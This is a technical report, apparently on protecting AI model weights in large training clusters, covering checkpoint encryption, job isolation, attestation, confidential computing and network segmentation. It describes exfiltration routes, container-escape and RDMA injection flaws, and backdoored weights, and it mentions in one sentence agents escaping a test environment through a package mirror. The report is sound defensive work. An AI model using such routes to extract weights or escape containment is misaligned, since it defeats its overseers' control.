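Cloud storage doesn't always separate permission to write from permission to read. On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, uploading a file encrypted with a managed key requires permission to generate a key, while downloading it requires permission to decrypt. But a multipart upload, which sends a large file in pieces, requires both. A job that saves its checkpoints this way also has permission to decrypt them, so only the lack of storage read permission prevents it from reading them back.

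The example's hosts can avoid this because they encrypt checkpoints before uploading them. For each file, the host generates a random key, encrypts the file with it, encrypts the key with the key service's public key, and erases the unencrypted key. Only the key service can then recover the file's key. The host doesn't need decryption permission, and it can keep encrypting checkpoints if the key service is down.

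Separate rights don't stop malicious code on a host from reading the weights in that host's memory. But in the example, each host holds only a sixteenth of the model, and an attacker who takes over one host can't get the rest from the weight store without permission to read it.

The write permission should also cover only new files. Otherwise, malicious code could overwrite or delete the clean checkpoints the company needs for recovery.

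### Fresh approval at each restart

Large jobs restart often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the 466 interruptions in 54 days that the example uses, or one every 2.8 hours. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. That would be 4.6 a day for the example's 2,000 hosts. For 100,000 GPUs, the paper gives a rate of one failure every 18 minutes.

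A restart is a convenient time to check the job's image against the latest list of malicious packages, because the job has already stopped. However, frequent restarts weaken one condition in the example access policy, which releases a checkpoint key if the scheduler has recorded a restart in the past hour. That condition would hold for roughly a third of the run at the 2024 rate, and almost all the time with a failure every 18 minutes. It would be better for the scheduler to give each host a single-use approval at each restart that expires after perhaps ten minutes.

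Restarts can also bring in new code. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 17.3% of incidents across 778,135 training jobs over three months were deliberate restarts to change code or data. ByteDance saves less urgent changes for the next failure and applies them without rebuilding the job's environment. This avoids an extra interruption, but the new code isn't part of the approved container image, so the approval at restart has to cover it separately.

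Some recovery systems bypass the weight store. ByteDance's system keeps backup checkpoints in the memory and on the local disks of other hosts, and Meta's lets recovering GPUs fetch a checkpoint directly from other GPUs. The key service receives no request in either case, so the scheduler has to approve each host before that host joins the job.

Meta's newer design restarts only the group of GPUs that contains the failure while the others keep training, so a healthy group could go for weeks without a fresh approval. To renew approvals, Meta could restart each group in turn, perhaps once a day. The Llama 3 run already had at least one interruption a day for maintenance such as firmware and Linux upgrades.

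### Re-evaluating access between restarts

A company can also react to new information without waiting for a restart. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines messages that one system can send to others when a session, credential, device or risk level changes. The standard covers "human or robotic users". In a training cluster, the package inventory could report that a host is running a malicious library, and the key service could then refuse that host's next request.

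The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) describes how different vendors' products should handle revoked sessions, changed credentials and devices that no longer comply with policy. It doesn't describe a use for the risk-level message, so a company that wants to use that message may have more integration work to do.

The key service and the scheduler both need to receive the messages, because the key service can refuse new requests but only the scheduler can stop the job.

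### When the policy service is down

If a policy service stops working, the systems that depend on it can either allow requests they can't check (fail open) or refuse them (fail closed). Rose and colleagues warn that an outage could stop an entire organisation from functioning, and suggest running copies of the service in several locations.

Copies don't help if they all receive the same bad policy. On 12 June 2025, a policy with blank fields crashed the Google Cloud service that checks requests against quotas and other policies. According to Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced, policy data reaches every region almost instantly. In another part of the report, quoted in ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, Google wrote that it would have caught the fault in staging if it had introduced the new check gradually.

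Google promised to make the service fail open. This is sensible for a quota, where the worst result is usually a customer using too much. For model weights, failing open would give an attacker a reason to crash the policy service.

An access system can fail closed without stopping everything. BTW Media's *one policy every region* notes that Google's outage didn't directly affect infrastructure that was already running. A training job can likewise continue with the weights it has in memory and wait for approval only if it needs to restart.

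If the policy service is down for an hour, stopping the whole job would waste 16,000 GPU-hours, or $32,000 at an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour. If only restarts have to wait, the loss depends on the interruption rate, *λ*. At the 2024 rate, *λ* is 0.36 an hour, so the chance of an interruption during the outage is 1 − e^(−*λ*), or about 30%. The average time lost is 1 − (1 − e^(−*λ*))/*λ* = 0.16 hours. That is about 2,600 GPU-hours, or $5,000, which seems worth paying to avoid releasing weights without a check.

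| Request during an outage | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Continue training | Allow for a few hours | The job already has the weights |
| Save a checkpoint | Allow; keep the encrypted file on local disks if necessary | Refusing would risk losing training progress |
| Resume from local copies on the same hosts with the same code | Allow for a few hours | It gives no new host or program access |
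| Add a replacement host or change the code | Refuse | Nobody can check the newcomer |
| Read from the weight store, export weights or change the policy | Refuse | A mistake could expose the whole model |

The time limits matter because approvals become less reliable as they age. In July 2025, part of Google's network lost contact with the system controlling it and failed open, as Google had intended. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* reproduces Google's explanation that this worked until someone changed the network's layout, which left its routing information out of date and disrupted traffic. A job running on old approvals could similarly keep using a library after it has been found to be malicious.

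Identity certificates also limit how long a job can run without the policy service. SPIFFE has a setting that keeps certificates valid through an outage of at least 24 hours, but it requires another 12 hours of margin, so each certificate must last at least 36 hours. A one-hour certificate covers an outage of only 30 to 60 minutes. For jobs that handle weights, the one-hour certificate is probably still better, as long as the connections between GPUs don't depend on it, because the job can keep training after the certificate expires and upload its checkpoints later.

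### Taking access back from a running job

Revoking credentials isn't enough to cut off malicious code that is still running, because the code could get new ones. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a command that blocks every temporary credential issued for a role (a set of permissions that programs can take on) before the command or within about 30 seconds after it. Credentials issued later still work. The command also cuts off every other user of the role, which is another reason to give each job its own role.

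The company therefore has to remove the job's right to renew its credentials, then stop the job on all 2,000 hosts, since they all run the same image. If it blocks the hosts' outgoing connections first, the code can't send more data while the job shuts down.

Ending the training process may leave backup checkpoints of the weights in other hosts' memory or on local disks, so the company next needs to power the machines off and erase the disks. If investigators save a copy of a host's memory before the shutdown, that file contains weights and needs the same protection as a checkpoint.

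The company then replaces every credential the job could read and re-encrypts any checkpoint whose key the job received. Re-encryption protects a checkpoint from a thief who has the old key only if the thief hasn't already copied the file and the company deletes the old version.

Finally, the company restarts the job from a trusted image without the malicious library. The usual fast recovery methods could bring the library back because they reuse existing software. ByteDance's in-place restarts, for example, keep the job's environment, and its spare hosts have the image and libraries installed in advance. The company therefore has to rebuild the spares as well as the hosts that were running the job.

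Rebuilding takes longer than an ordinary recovery, which Wan and colleagues say often takes more than ten minutes at 10,000 GPUs. Even a six-hour rebuild would use only 96,000 GPU-hours, less than 0.5% of the example run, so it would be hard to justify leaving a suspect job running to avoid it.

### Which checkpoints to trust

Malicious code that can read the weights in memory can usually change them too, for example to make the model misbehave when it sees a particular phrase. The company needs to find the last checkpoint saved before the malicious version of the library first ran. It can use build records to find when that version entered the training image, and the scheduler's log to find when the job first used that image. A checkpoint from before then should be safe from this library if its hash still matches a record the job couldn't change.

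If the library ran for five days before anyone noticed, the company would lose 1.92 million GPU-hours by going back to the point before it ran. That is 9% of the run, or $3.8 million at the same illustrative price.

Examining the later checkpoints is unlikely to show whether they are safe. Salpekar and colleagues traced one hardware fault to 32 parameters out of two trillion, but those values had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. An attacker would presumably make smaller changes, which would be harder to detect.

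Repeating part of the training gives better evidence. A company could rerun the training between two saved checkpoints with a clean image and see whether it gets the same weights. This works only if the original run was exactly repeatable. To find faulty machines, Meta runs a test version of training on single hosts with the same data and deterministic operations, then compares the checkpoints. It had to turn off some optimisations to make these tests repeatable. ByteDance sometimes goes back several steps after a manual restart and checks that the training results match bit for bit, so exact repetition seems possible in large jobs, at least for short stretches.

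The five days contain about 54 intervals between checkpoints. Rerunning five chosen at random would have only a 9% chance of catching a change made in a single interval. Rerunning all 54 would take as much computing as retraining from the clean checkpoint, so the company might as well retrain and keep the new weights.

The company also has to check the training data before it retrains. In the running example, the data-processing workers use the same malicious library, which could have altered the cleaned data. The company should process that data again from the raw files, or retraining could put the attacker's changes back into the model.

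## Keeping third-party code away from the weights inside a job

In the example run, the malicious library is meant to speed up data loading. It has to read text and produce batches of numbers, and it can reach the model only because Python loaded it into the same process. If the company runs it somewhere else, the library loses that access, even if nobody finds out that it is malicious.

Third-party code can be kept away from the weights by running it in a restricted part of the same program, on another machine, or somewhere in between. Stronger separation generally takes more engineering, though for data loading it needn't slow training much.

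### Boundaries inside one operating system

The weakest option is to restrict what a library can do within Python. Python once included a module for this, `rexec`, but its developers disabled it in 2003 because they couldn't fix its security holes. Python code can inspect almost any object in its process, and can often use those objects to recover the functions a restriction removed. Many machine-learning libraries also contain compiled code, which can read the process's memory without going through Python. Blocking certain functions is easy and might stop a careless attacker, but it can't protect weights that share a process with the library.

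A separate process is a real boundary because the operating system stops ordinary programs from reading one another's memory. PyTorch's standard data loader can use worker processes, but for speed rather than security. The training script normally imports the data library too, so the library's code runs in the main process before any worker starts. The workers use the same account as the main process, which on Linux can let them read its memory through the debugging interface. They also send batches back using pickle, so a malicious worker could return an object that runs code in the main process.

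To fix this, the company has to run the loader as a separate program, with its own account and no access to GPUs or debugging functions. The loader and the training program should exchange plain arrays of numbers. Copying a batch between them takes very little time compared with a training step of many seconds. They still share a kernel, the part of the operating system that controls memory and devices, so a kernel flaw could let the loader take over the host.

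Containers share the host's kernel as well. They limit which files, processes and devices a program can see, with almost no slowdown. Containers that use GPUs usually also depend on the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, privileged software that connects them to the host's GPUs and drivers. This toolkit has had a series of serious flaws.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024) describes a flaw in NVIDIA Container Toolkit versions up to 1.16.1 that could give a specially made container image access to the host's files. NVIDIA released a fix in September 2024, but Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* reports that versions up to 1.17.3 were still vulnerable by default. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025) shows that the remaining flaw got its own entry on 12 February 2025. A company that installed the first fix as soon as OpenCVE listed the original flaw could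 therefore have remained exposed for 139 days before the second entry appeared.

In July 2025, Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* described a different flaw in versions up to 1.17.7 that let a malicious image take full control of the host. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists another flaw, published on 1 July 2026. Version 1.19.1 fixes it, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*.

The 2024 and 2025 attacks all needed a specially made image. A package that runs code with full privileges during an image build can change much of the image, so a compromised dependency could plausibly have prepared some of these attacks. A data-loading container doesn't need a GPU, so the company can run it without the toolkit and avoid these flaws. Wiz recommends always adding at least one barrier stronger than a container, such as a virtual machine.

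### Virtual machines and separate hosts

Each virtual machine has its own kernel. Code inside it can reach the host only through the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and its virtual devices. This leaves much less to attack, but escapes do happen. In 2015, researchers found that code could break out of many virtual machines through a flaw in a virtual floppy-disk controller, a device that hardly anyone still used. Running the data loader in a virtual machine takes some memory and processor time from the host, but the GPU work can stay outside it.

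A separate host shares no kernel, hypervisor or processor with the machine that holds the weights, so the remaining route to the weights is the network connection between them. A company should keep this connection very simple, because the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July did so through a package mirror they were allowed to use.

The connection can also be slow when the training data is text. Meta trained Llama 3 on batches of up to 16 million tokens (word fragments encoded as numbers). At four bytes per token, the largest batch is 64 MB for the whole cluster. If a step takes 20 seconds, the example run needs only 3.2 MB/s of training data.

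Over 54 days, that adds up to about 15 TB, only slightly more than one checkpoint. The data hosts could therefore prepare every batch in advance and write it to storage, so the GPU hosts would never need a live connection to the data hosts. However, the company would have to prepare new files whenever it changed the mix of training data. Images and video would need much more bandwidth and storage.

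### One training job, redesigned

Before the redesign, one Python process per GPU imports the training framework, the data loader, the tokeniser, a storage client and a metrics library. All of them can read the weights in that process. The redesign keeps only a small, reviewed core in the process that holds the weights.

| Part of the job | Where it runs | Can it read the weights? | What it exchanges with the core |
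|---|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser and data loader | Data hosts | No | Sends arrays of token numbers |
| Training core | GPU hosts | Yes | |
| Storage client | Separate virtual machine on each GPU host | No | Encrypted checkpoints in both directions |
| Metrics library | Metrics host | No | Receives 1,000 numbers per step |
| Evaluation software | Evaluation hosts, which send prompts to an inference server | No | Nothing |

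The core checks that each batch has the expected length and that every number refers to a real token. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, it rejects any number outside the range 0 to 127,999. These checks take a few lines of code, which a reviewer can read in minutes. Software for decoding images or compressed files is long and has a history of security flaws, so it should run on the data hosts.

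Metrics leave the core in fixed-size records. If each step produces 1,000 four-byte numbers, the records for the whole run total about 0.93 GB, less than 0.05% of the size of the weights. Even if malicious code in the core controlled every number, it could send out only a tiny part of the model this way. The metrics host adds labels to the records and passes them to whatever dashboard the researchers use.

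The storage client is a good candidate to move away from the weights because cloud storage libraries tend to be large and have many dependencies. It handles only encrypted checkpoints, so it doesn't need to run next to the weights. A malicious client could still fail to save the checkpoints.

The malicious library now runs on the data hosts, where it can reach neither the weights in memory nor a checkpoint key. It can still tamper with the training data. To check for this, the company could prepare a random sample of the batches again, using a second loader built from different software, and compare the results.

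The redesign makes research less convenient. Under the old arrangement, a researcher who wanted to record an unusual value could add one line to the training script. That line now changes the reviewed core, so someone has to approve it. A company could reduce the inconvenience by having the core report a wide range of metrics from the start and by keeping the old arrangement for experiments on small models.

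### What has to stay with the weights

Some outside libraries have to stay where they can read the weights. In a white paper on confidential inference, Anthropic explains that a model's mathematical operations need direct access to the weights' values. In a training job, the libraries that need this access are the framework (usually PyTorch), the code that runs matrix multiplication and attention on the GPU, the optimiser, and the library that exchanges results between GPUs. The encryption code has to stay too, since it receives readable checkpoints.

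These libraries install other packages. PyTorch, for example, installs one for symbolic algebra and another for text templates. In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the name of a PyTorch dependency, `torchtriton`. For about five days, people who installed a nightly build of PyTorch with pip on Linux could get the attacker's version, which collected files and environment variables and sent them out. Moving the data loader to another host would not have stopped this attack, because PyTorch itself depended on the package.

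Still, a smaller core makes careful screening more realistic. Cutting the training image from 300 packages to 40 would reduce the estimated review time from 150 hours a month to 20. The real saving would be smaller, because a new PyTorch release takes far longer than two hours to review, but the company could use some of the saved time to review those releases.

The core also needs protection from other software on the host. Monitoring agents, device drivers and the container toolkit often run with full privileges, so a malicious update to any of them could read the core's memory. The company can remove the agents it doesn't need and review the rest as carefully as it reviews the core.

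### Signed code and hardware attestation

After the company approves the core, it has to make sure the GPU hosts run nothing else in its place. An allow-list of signed code does this. The build system signs each approved file, and the hosts refuse to run any file without a valid signature.

The signature check has to cover every Python module as well as the compiled programs. Training frameworks make this harder because they can generate GPU code tuned to the model and the hardware while a job runs. Under a strict allow-list, the company would have to generate that code in the build system and sign it there.

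The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues would take the check further by requiring the GPU or other accelerator itself to verify signatures on all the code it executes, down to the individual operations that make up a workload. An attacker who took over the host could then not load new code onto the accelerator.

A key service can't check which software another machine has loaded without hardware attestation. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes how this works on its Blackwell GPUs. During manufacture, NVIDIA puts a private signing key in each GPU that is never exposed to software. The GPU uses this key to sign a report on its state. An attestation service compares the report, along with measurements from the host's processor, with known good values. If they match, the key service can release the key that decrypts the weights.

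According to NVIDIA, this typically happens once, at startup. Repeating it would have limited benefit because the measurements mainly describe the software present at launch.

### What confidential computing protects, and what it costs

Confidential computing combines attestation with memory protection. On current NVIDIA systems, the job usually runs in a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts, and the GPUs run in a mode that blocks host access. This protects the weights from the monitoring agents and other privileged software outside the virtual machine. An attacker who took full control of the host through a container flaw would find only encrypted memory.

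Irregular, an AI security company whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's report on securing weights, notes that RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for models that need SL4 or SL5 protection. How much it slows a job depends heavily on the workload. The table converts published results to the extra time needed for the same work, because some tests measured time and others throughput.

| Test | Hardware | Workload | Extra time |
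|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 GPUs | Training a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 11% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 GPUs | Training a 41-billion-parameter dense model, 16-bit | 13% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 GPUs | The same dense model, 8-bit | 24% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 GPUs | Fine-tuning all of a 31-billion-parameter model | 22% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 GPUs | Fine-tuning all of a 70-billion-parameter model | 27% |
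| NVIDIA | B300 GPUs | Inference with a 397-billion-parameter model | 1–8% |

The lower training figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). In their tests, encrypted communication between GPUs caused the whole slowdown in training, while the arithmetic ran at full speed. Inference throughput was about 1–3% below normal when well configured, but standard software without the right settings lost 30–40%.

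In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) found larger performance losses in training, partly because each instruction from the processor to the GPU takes longer in confidential mode. Fine-tuning methods that update only a small set of added weights slowed the most, taking 42–48% longer, because they do less arithmetic between instructions. Verma and Drean used different models and software from Asad and Grunseid, and ran each training test only once per mode, so the gap between the two sets of results isn't surprising. All four researchers work for companies in the confidential computing business, so they are less likely to have exaggerated the slowdown.

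If the example run slowed by 11–27%, it would take 6 to 14 days longer. At $2 per GPU-hour, the extra time would cost about $5 million to $11 million.

The actual slowdown could be much larger, because these tests used single hosts and the example run has 2,000. Network cards normally read and write GPU memory directly using RDMA, but Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this. The data must instead go through the host's processor, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 GB/s per GPU, while the example's network links run at 50 GB/s. If a training step normally spent 10% of its time waiting for traffic between hosts, and that traffic became five times slower, the step would take 40% longer.

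Newer hardware should help. A standard called TDISP would let GPUs and network cards exchange data directly within the protected area, but the system that Asad and Grunseid tested didn't support it yet. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends confidential computing to a rack of 72 GPUs, with performance close to what it would be without encryption, though its product page gives no measurements. A run on 16,000 GPUs would need more than 220 such racks, so much of the traffic would still have to travel between racks.

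For now, confidential computing looks practical for inference but hard to justify for a large training run on hosts that the developer controls. Splitting up the job is probably a better first step for such a run, because it deals directly with malicious libraries.

### An approved image can still be malicious

Suppose the malicious package is one of the 40 in the core, and the reviewers miss it. The image has a valid signature, the GPU signs an accurate report, and every measurement matches, so the package can read the weights inside the protected area. The checks have all worked correctly, but they only confirm that the approved image is running.

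NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* acknowledges that confidential execution ensures that verified software runs but "doesn't prevent vulnerabilities within the application". For the same reason, confidential execution doesn't stop a deliberate backdoor in an approved package. Encrypting the job's memory can even help the attacker slightly, because security tools on the host can no longer inspect it.

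Attestation is still useful after someone discovers the malicious package. If the company keeps the signed reports, it can find out which hosts ran the affected image and when. Attackers who controlled those hosts couldn't forge the reports.

### Permitted operations that leak data in combination

Thiergart and colleagues propose moving the boundary so that even the Python process on the host can't read the weights. In their draft, the accelerator is its own security domain. Weights arrive encrypted, the accelerator decrypts them internally, and it encrypts them again before sending anything to memory the host can access. The host can't override this, even with full privileges. A malicious Python library could tell the accelerator which operations to perform but couldn't read its memory.

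Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's current Blackwell GPUs depend on the protected area in the host's processor. A malicious library in the job runs inside that area. They also note that commercial threat models leave out physical attacks on the chip.

Even with an independent accelerator, a library that controls the order of operations might be able to extract the weights. Thiergart and colleagues warn that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent an attacker from combining individually permitted operations to leak data. A simple example combines matrix multiplication with returning a result to the host, both of which most models need. Multiplying a table of weights *W* by the identity matrix *I*, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, gives *WI = W*. If the host can request this multiplication and then retrieve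 the result, it receives the weights. Both operations carry valid signatures, so checking each one separately doesn't prevent the leak.

The draft names two possible remedies. In the first, the accelerator's firmware checks the order of operations as well as the operations themselves. The company approves a sequence for a training step, and the firmware refuses to run anything outside it. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's AI processors, takes a similar approach and doesn't require trusting the host's processor. This seems well suited to training, which repeats nearly the same step hundreds of thousands of times. But someone must check that the approved sequence doesn't contain a leak, and accelerator makers must build the feature into their products, which can take years.

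The second remedy is to combine many small operations into one larger GPU program, called a fused kernel, and to allow only fused kernels that the company has verified. The intermediate results stay inside the kernel, so the host can't request them. The company would have to show that no kernel leaks data, alone or together with the others. It could adopt this remedy without waiting for the accelerator maker, but engineers would have to write and verify new kernels whenever researchers changed the model's design.

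Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether both remedies are feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research. They also don't know whether accelerators that meet the draft's other hardware requirements will be available in time.

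## Dividing the cluster network when GPU traffic cannot be checked request by request

The redesigned training job keeps the malicious data-loading library on the data hosts, away from the weights. This works only if the network stops code on a data host from reaching the GPU hosts or the weight store some other way. On ordinary networks, a company can do this with micro-segmentation, which puts the data hosts, the GPU hosts and the store in separate zones. The GPU fabric is much harder to control because it carries too much traffic to check each transfer against policy, and its transfers bypass the operating system, where many of the usual checks run.

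### Default-deny rules on the ordinary networks

In *Pro-ZD* (2026), a micro-segmentation rule specifies a source zone, a destination zone, a protocol and a range of ports (the numbers that identify services on a machine). The rules list only the connections the company permits, and the firewall blocks everything else. This approach is called default deny. The table gives a possible set of rules for the example cluster.

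| Permitted connection | Lateral movement that the rules block |
|---|---|
| Laptops to a login gateway | Code on a laptop connecting straight to a GPU host or the weight store |
| Login gateway to the scheduler's job-submission service | An intruder on the gateway changing the scheduler's own settings |
| Scheduler to the agent on each host | Code on a data host starting a container on a GPU host |
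| GPU hosts to the weight store, and data hosts to a separate store for training data | Code on a data host opening the file system that holds checkpoints |
| Data hosts to one port on the GPU hosts, for arrays of token numbers | Code on a data host logging in to a GPU host with a stolen key |
| GPU hosts to one another, only on the ports that training software needs to start up | An intruder on one GPU host logging in to the next |
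| Administrators' gateway to the management network | Code that controls one host reinstalling the software on another |

The management rule matters because many servers contain a small controller that works independently of the main operating system. Administrators use it to restart an unresponsive machine or install a new operating system, and an intruder who reached it could do the same.

The storage rule makes up for a weakness in file permissions. Most supercomputer file systems rely on the machine that opens them to enforce permissions, according to NIST's guide to securing supercomputers, *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024). A rogue machine that can connect to such a file system therefore controls every file on it. If checkpoints and training data shared one file system, code that took full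 control of a data host could read both. Encrypting the checkpoints would protect their contents, but the code could still delete them.

These rules don't block misuse of a permitted connection. Malicious code on a researcher's laptop can still go through the login gateway and submit a job in the researcher's name. Guo and colleagues warn that, in some configurations, anyone with full control of one compute host has full control of every system in the cluster, because the hosts trust one another's administrators. The company has to remove that shared trust as well as restrict the network.

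A company can enforce segmentation rules in switches and firewalls or in software on each host. *Micro-Segmentation Anomaly Detection in Zero-Trust Software-Defined Network Fabrics* (2026) notes that early host software isolated programs well but used a lot of the host's resources. It also cites Basta and colleagues, who found that segmented networks were significantly less exposed to attack than flat ones. Switches also suit GPU hosts because malicious code with full control of a host can't turn them off.

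Keeping the rules up to date is probably the hardest part. A machine that cleans data on Monday might join the training run on Tuesday, and spare hosts regularly replace failed ones. Rose and colleagues say that simple firewalls can provide some features of micro-segmentation, but call them a very poor choice because they are costly to administer and slow to adapt. It makes more sense for the scheduler to generate the rules when it assigns a host to a job and remove them when the job ends.

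### Why the fabric has no enforcement point

On an ordinary connection, a program gives its data to the operating system, which can apply firewall rules before passing the data to the network card. RDMA skips this step. A program first registers a region of memory with its network card and receives a key for that region. It then connects to a program on another machine and sends that program the key and the region's address. The other machine can then read or write the region through the two network cards. The transfer doesn't involve the program that owns the memory or pass through its operating system.

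An extension called GPUDirect RDMA gives network cards direct access to GPU memory. *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains that this avoids copying data through the host's memory, which could slow training.

Training software uses these transfers mainly for collective operations, in which many GPUs exchange data at once. In an all-reduce, for example, every GPU contributes its gradients (the values used to update the weights) and receives the total. Each collective involves many transfers between pairs of GPUs, and the job repeats them at every training step.

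Guo and colleagues warn that direct memory access between hosts can bypass operating system protections such as SELinux, a Linux feature that restricts what each program may do. According to *The Computer System Trail* (2026), this kind of memory access also prevents the use of TLS, the encryption that protects most web traffic.

The network card checks that each request carries the right memory key, but this shows only that the sender has the key. The card doesn't consult the decision point about whether the sender should still have the key or what the data will be used for.

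The volume of traffic makes checking each request impractical. At 400 Gbit/s, or 50 GB/s, one GPU's link carries about 12.2 million packets of 4,096 bytes each second. The 16,000 GPUs in the example could together send about 195 billion packets a second. If one server could make a million policy decisions a second, the cluster would need 195,000 such servers, or nearly 100 for every GPU host. Checking each 1 MB transfer instead of each packet would still require 800 million decisions a second.

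Checking each GPU request at a gateway would be of little use even if it were possible, because the traffic would appear only as long runs of numbers, with nothing to show whether a malicious library had substituted weights for gradients.

### Setting the rules before the job starts

The company can instead decide which machines may communicate when the job starts, and have the hardware enforce that decision. This is compatible with Rose and colleagues' architecture, in which the decision point uses a separate control network to set up a path before any data flows along it. If each GPU in the example needs connections to 100 others, there are 800,000 connections to check. Checking them all during a ten-minute startup would require about 1,300 decisions a second, which is manageable.

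InfiniBand networks are divided mainly with partitions. A central program called the subnet manager gives each network card a list of partition numbers, and the card rejects packets whose number isn't on its list. The scheduler can have the subnet manager put the run's 2,000 hosts in their own partition. Since partition numbers aren't secret, the switches should check them too, in case an attacker takes over a network card. Ethernet fabrics can use virtual networks for the same purpose.

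Some network cards have their own processor and operating system. If the host cannot configure the card, the card can still enforce rules on connections and limit their speed after malicious code has taken full control of the host.

*MTRDMA* (2026) shows that checks at setup can work without slowing transfers. It limits how many connections and memory regions each tenant of a shared cluster can create. In one attack, a tenant created so many that the network card's internal cache overflowed, which cut another tenant's performance by 94.5%. The limits reduced this loss to 0.08%. However, they protect performance and do not keep data confidential. They also depend on software that intercepts a program's calls, so malicious code that can call the hardware interface directly may bypass them.

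The most important rule for protecting weights is that no machine in the partition should have another route out of the cluster. In the example, each of 16 hosts holds about 125 GB of the model. If the malicious library runs on all of them, the copies on 15 hosts could send their parts of the model to the sixteenth in about five seconds over its eight links. The transfer would not pass through any gateway, and the thief would then need only one machine with a way out.

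The rules also have to cover the end of a job. Guo and colleagues point out that one project's data can remain in memory and on GPUs when the next project starts, so they strongly recommend cleaning the hosts between jobs, for example by resetting the GPUs and rebooting. In the example, skipping this step could leave weights in GPU memory, where a less carefully reviewed job could read them.

### Weak authentication in RDMA

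RDMA's designers intended it for closed supercomputers, and its built-in protections are weak. *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) showed that attackers on the network or on a connected host could impersonate a legitimate sender, inject packets and gain unauthorised access to memory. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) cites such attacks as evidence that memory keys and packet sequence numbers aren't enough to stop someone from hijacking a connection.

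*ReDMArk*'s injection tool worked on RoCE, the version of RDMA that runs over Ethernet, but not on InfiniBand. *NeVerMore* (2022) extended the attack to InfiniBand and showed that a user without administrator rights could inject packets into other programs' connections on the same network card. The attack also worked against a protocol that connects computers to remote solid-state drives over RDMA, so it could give an intruder access to stored data.

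The redesigned training job runs the storage client in a virtual machine on each GPU host. If the client shared a network card with the training core, malicious code in the client might be able to interfere with the core's connections. The client should therefore have access only to the card for the storage network, which Lablup's cluster already keeps physically separate from the GPU fabric.

### Encryption in network cards and between GPUs

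Since the host's operating system isn't involved in RDMA transfers, the hardware has to do the encryption. sRDMA, an early research design, put authentication and encryption in the network card. Google's PSP protocol lets cards encrypt traffic without using the host's processor. But RDMA itself still doesn't include encryption, according to *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026).

Ultra Ethernet, a newer standard for AI and supercomputer networks, offers optional encryption. According to *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025), its security design drew on sRDMA and *ReDMArk*. The design groups network cards into "secure domains". A management service gives every card in a domain the same key, which the cards use to encrypt and authenticate packets. Cards outside the domain can't read the traffic or forge packets that members will accept. Switches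 are also outside the domain, but they can still mark packets to report congestion.

The design requires replacing a key after 2^27 to 2^34.5 packets, depending on the security assumptions. If all 16,000 GPUs in the example run used the shared key directly at full speed, they would reach even the higher limit, about 24 billion packets, in an eighth of a second. Ultra Ethernet avoids this by letting each card derive its own key from the shared one. At full speed, a card's key would then last between 11 seconds and 33 minutes, and the cards can replace these keys automatically. The encryption's 16-byte authentication tag adds only 0.4% to a 4,096-byte packet.

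A secure domain can cover one job or several. For a run that handles weights, it should cover only that job. Otherwise, a less important job in the same domain would have the key that protects the weights in transit. The management service can also remove a suspect host from the domain by changing the key.

Encryption doesn't help against the malicious library if the library runs inside the training job. The library can use the network card to send data to another member of the domain, and the card will encrypt the packets correctly. A secure domain is thus an implicit trust zone with better protection against outsiders.

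GPUs inside a host communicate over a separate connection called NVLink, which NVIDIA can also encrypt. Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead of this encryption on four B200 GPUs.

| Measurement | Without encryption | With encryption | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads by the GPUs' copy hardware | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12% |
| Writes by the GPUs' main processors | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | −18% |
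| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −16% |
| All-to-all (each GPU sends different data to every other) | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −13% |
| Delay for a short write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | About 4 times as long |

Asad and Grunseid report a 10% loss for both collective operations, but their bandwidth figures imply the larger losses shown here. The longer delay mainly hurts mixture-of-experts models, in which GPUs constantly send small pieces of work to one another.

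These measurements don't cover traffic between hosts, where encryption could have another drawback. Some InfiniBand switches speed up an all-reduce by adding the gradients themselves, and *ScaleAcross* (2026) describes this technique as the performance ceiling for collective operations. A switch can't add numbers it can't read, so end-to-end encryption would normally prevent this. Similarly, NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks a feature that lets the switches between GPUs send one message to several GPUs at once.

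For a company that owns its data centre and runs one job on the fabric, separating the fabric from everything else is probably more important than encrypting its traffic. Encryption becomes more valuable if other customers share the switches, or if the company expects attackers who could tamper with cables and network equipment.

### What supercomputer centres have done

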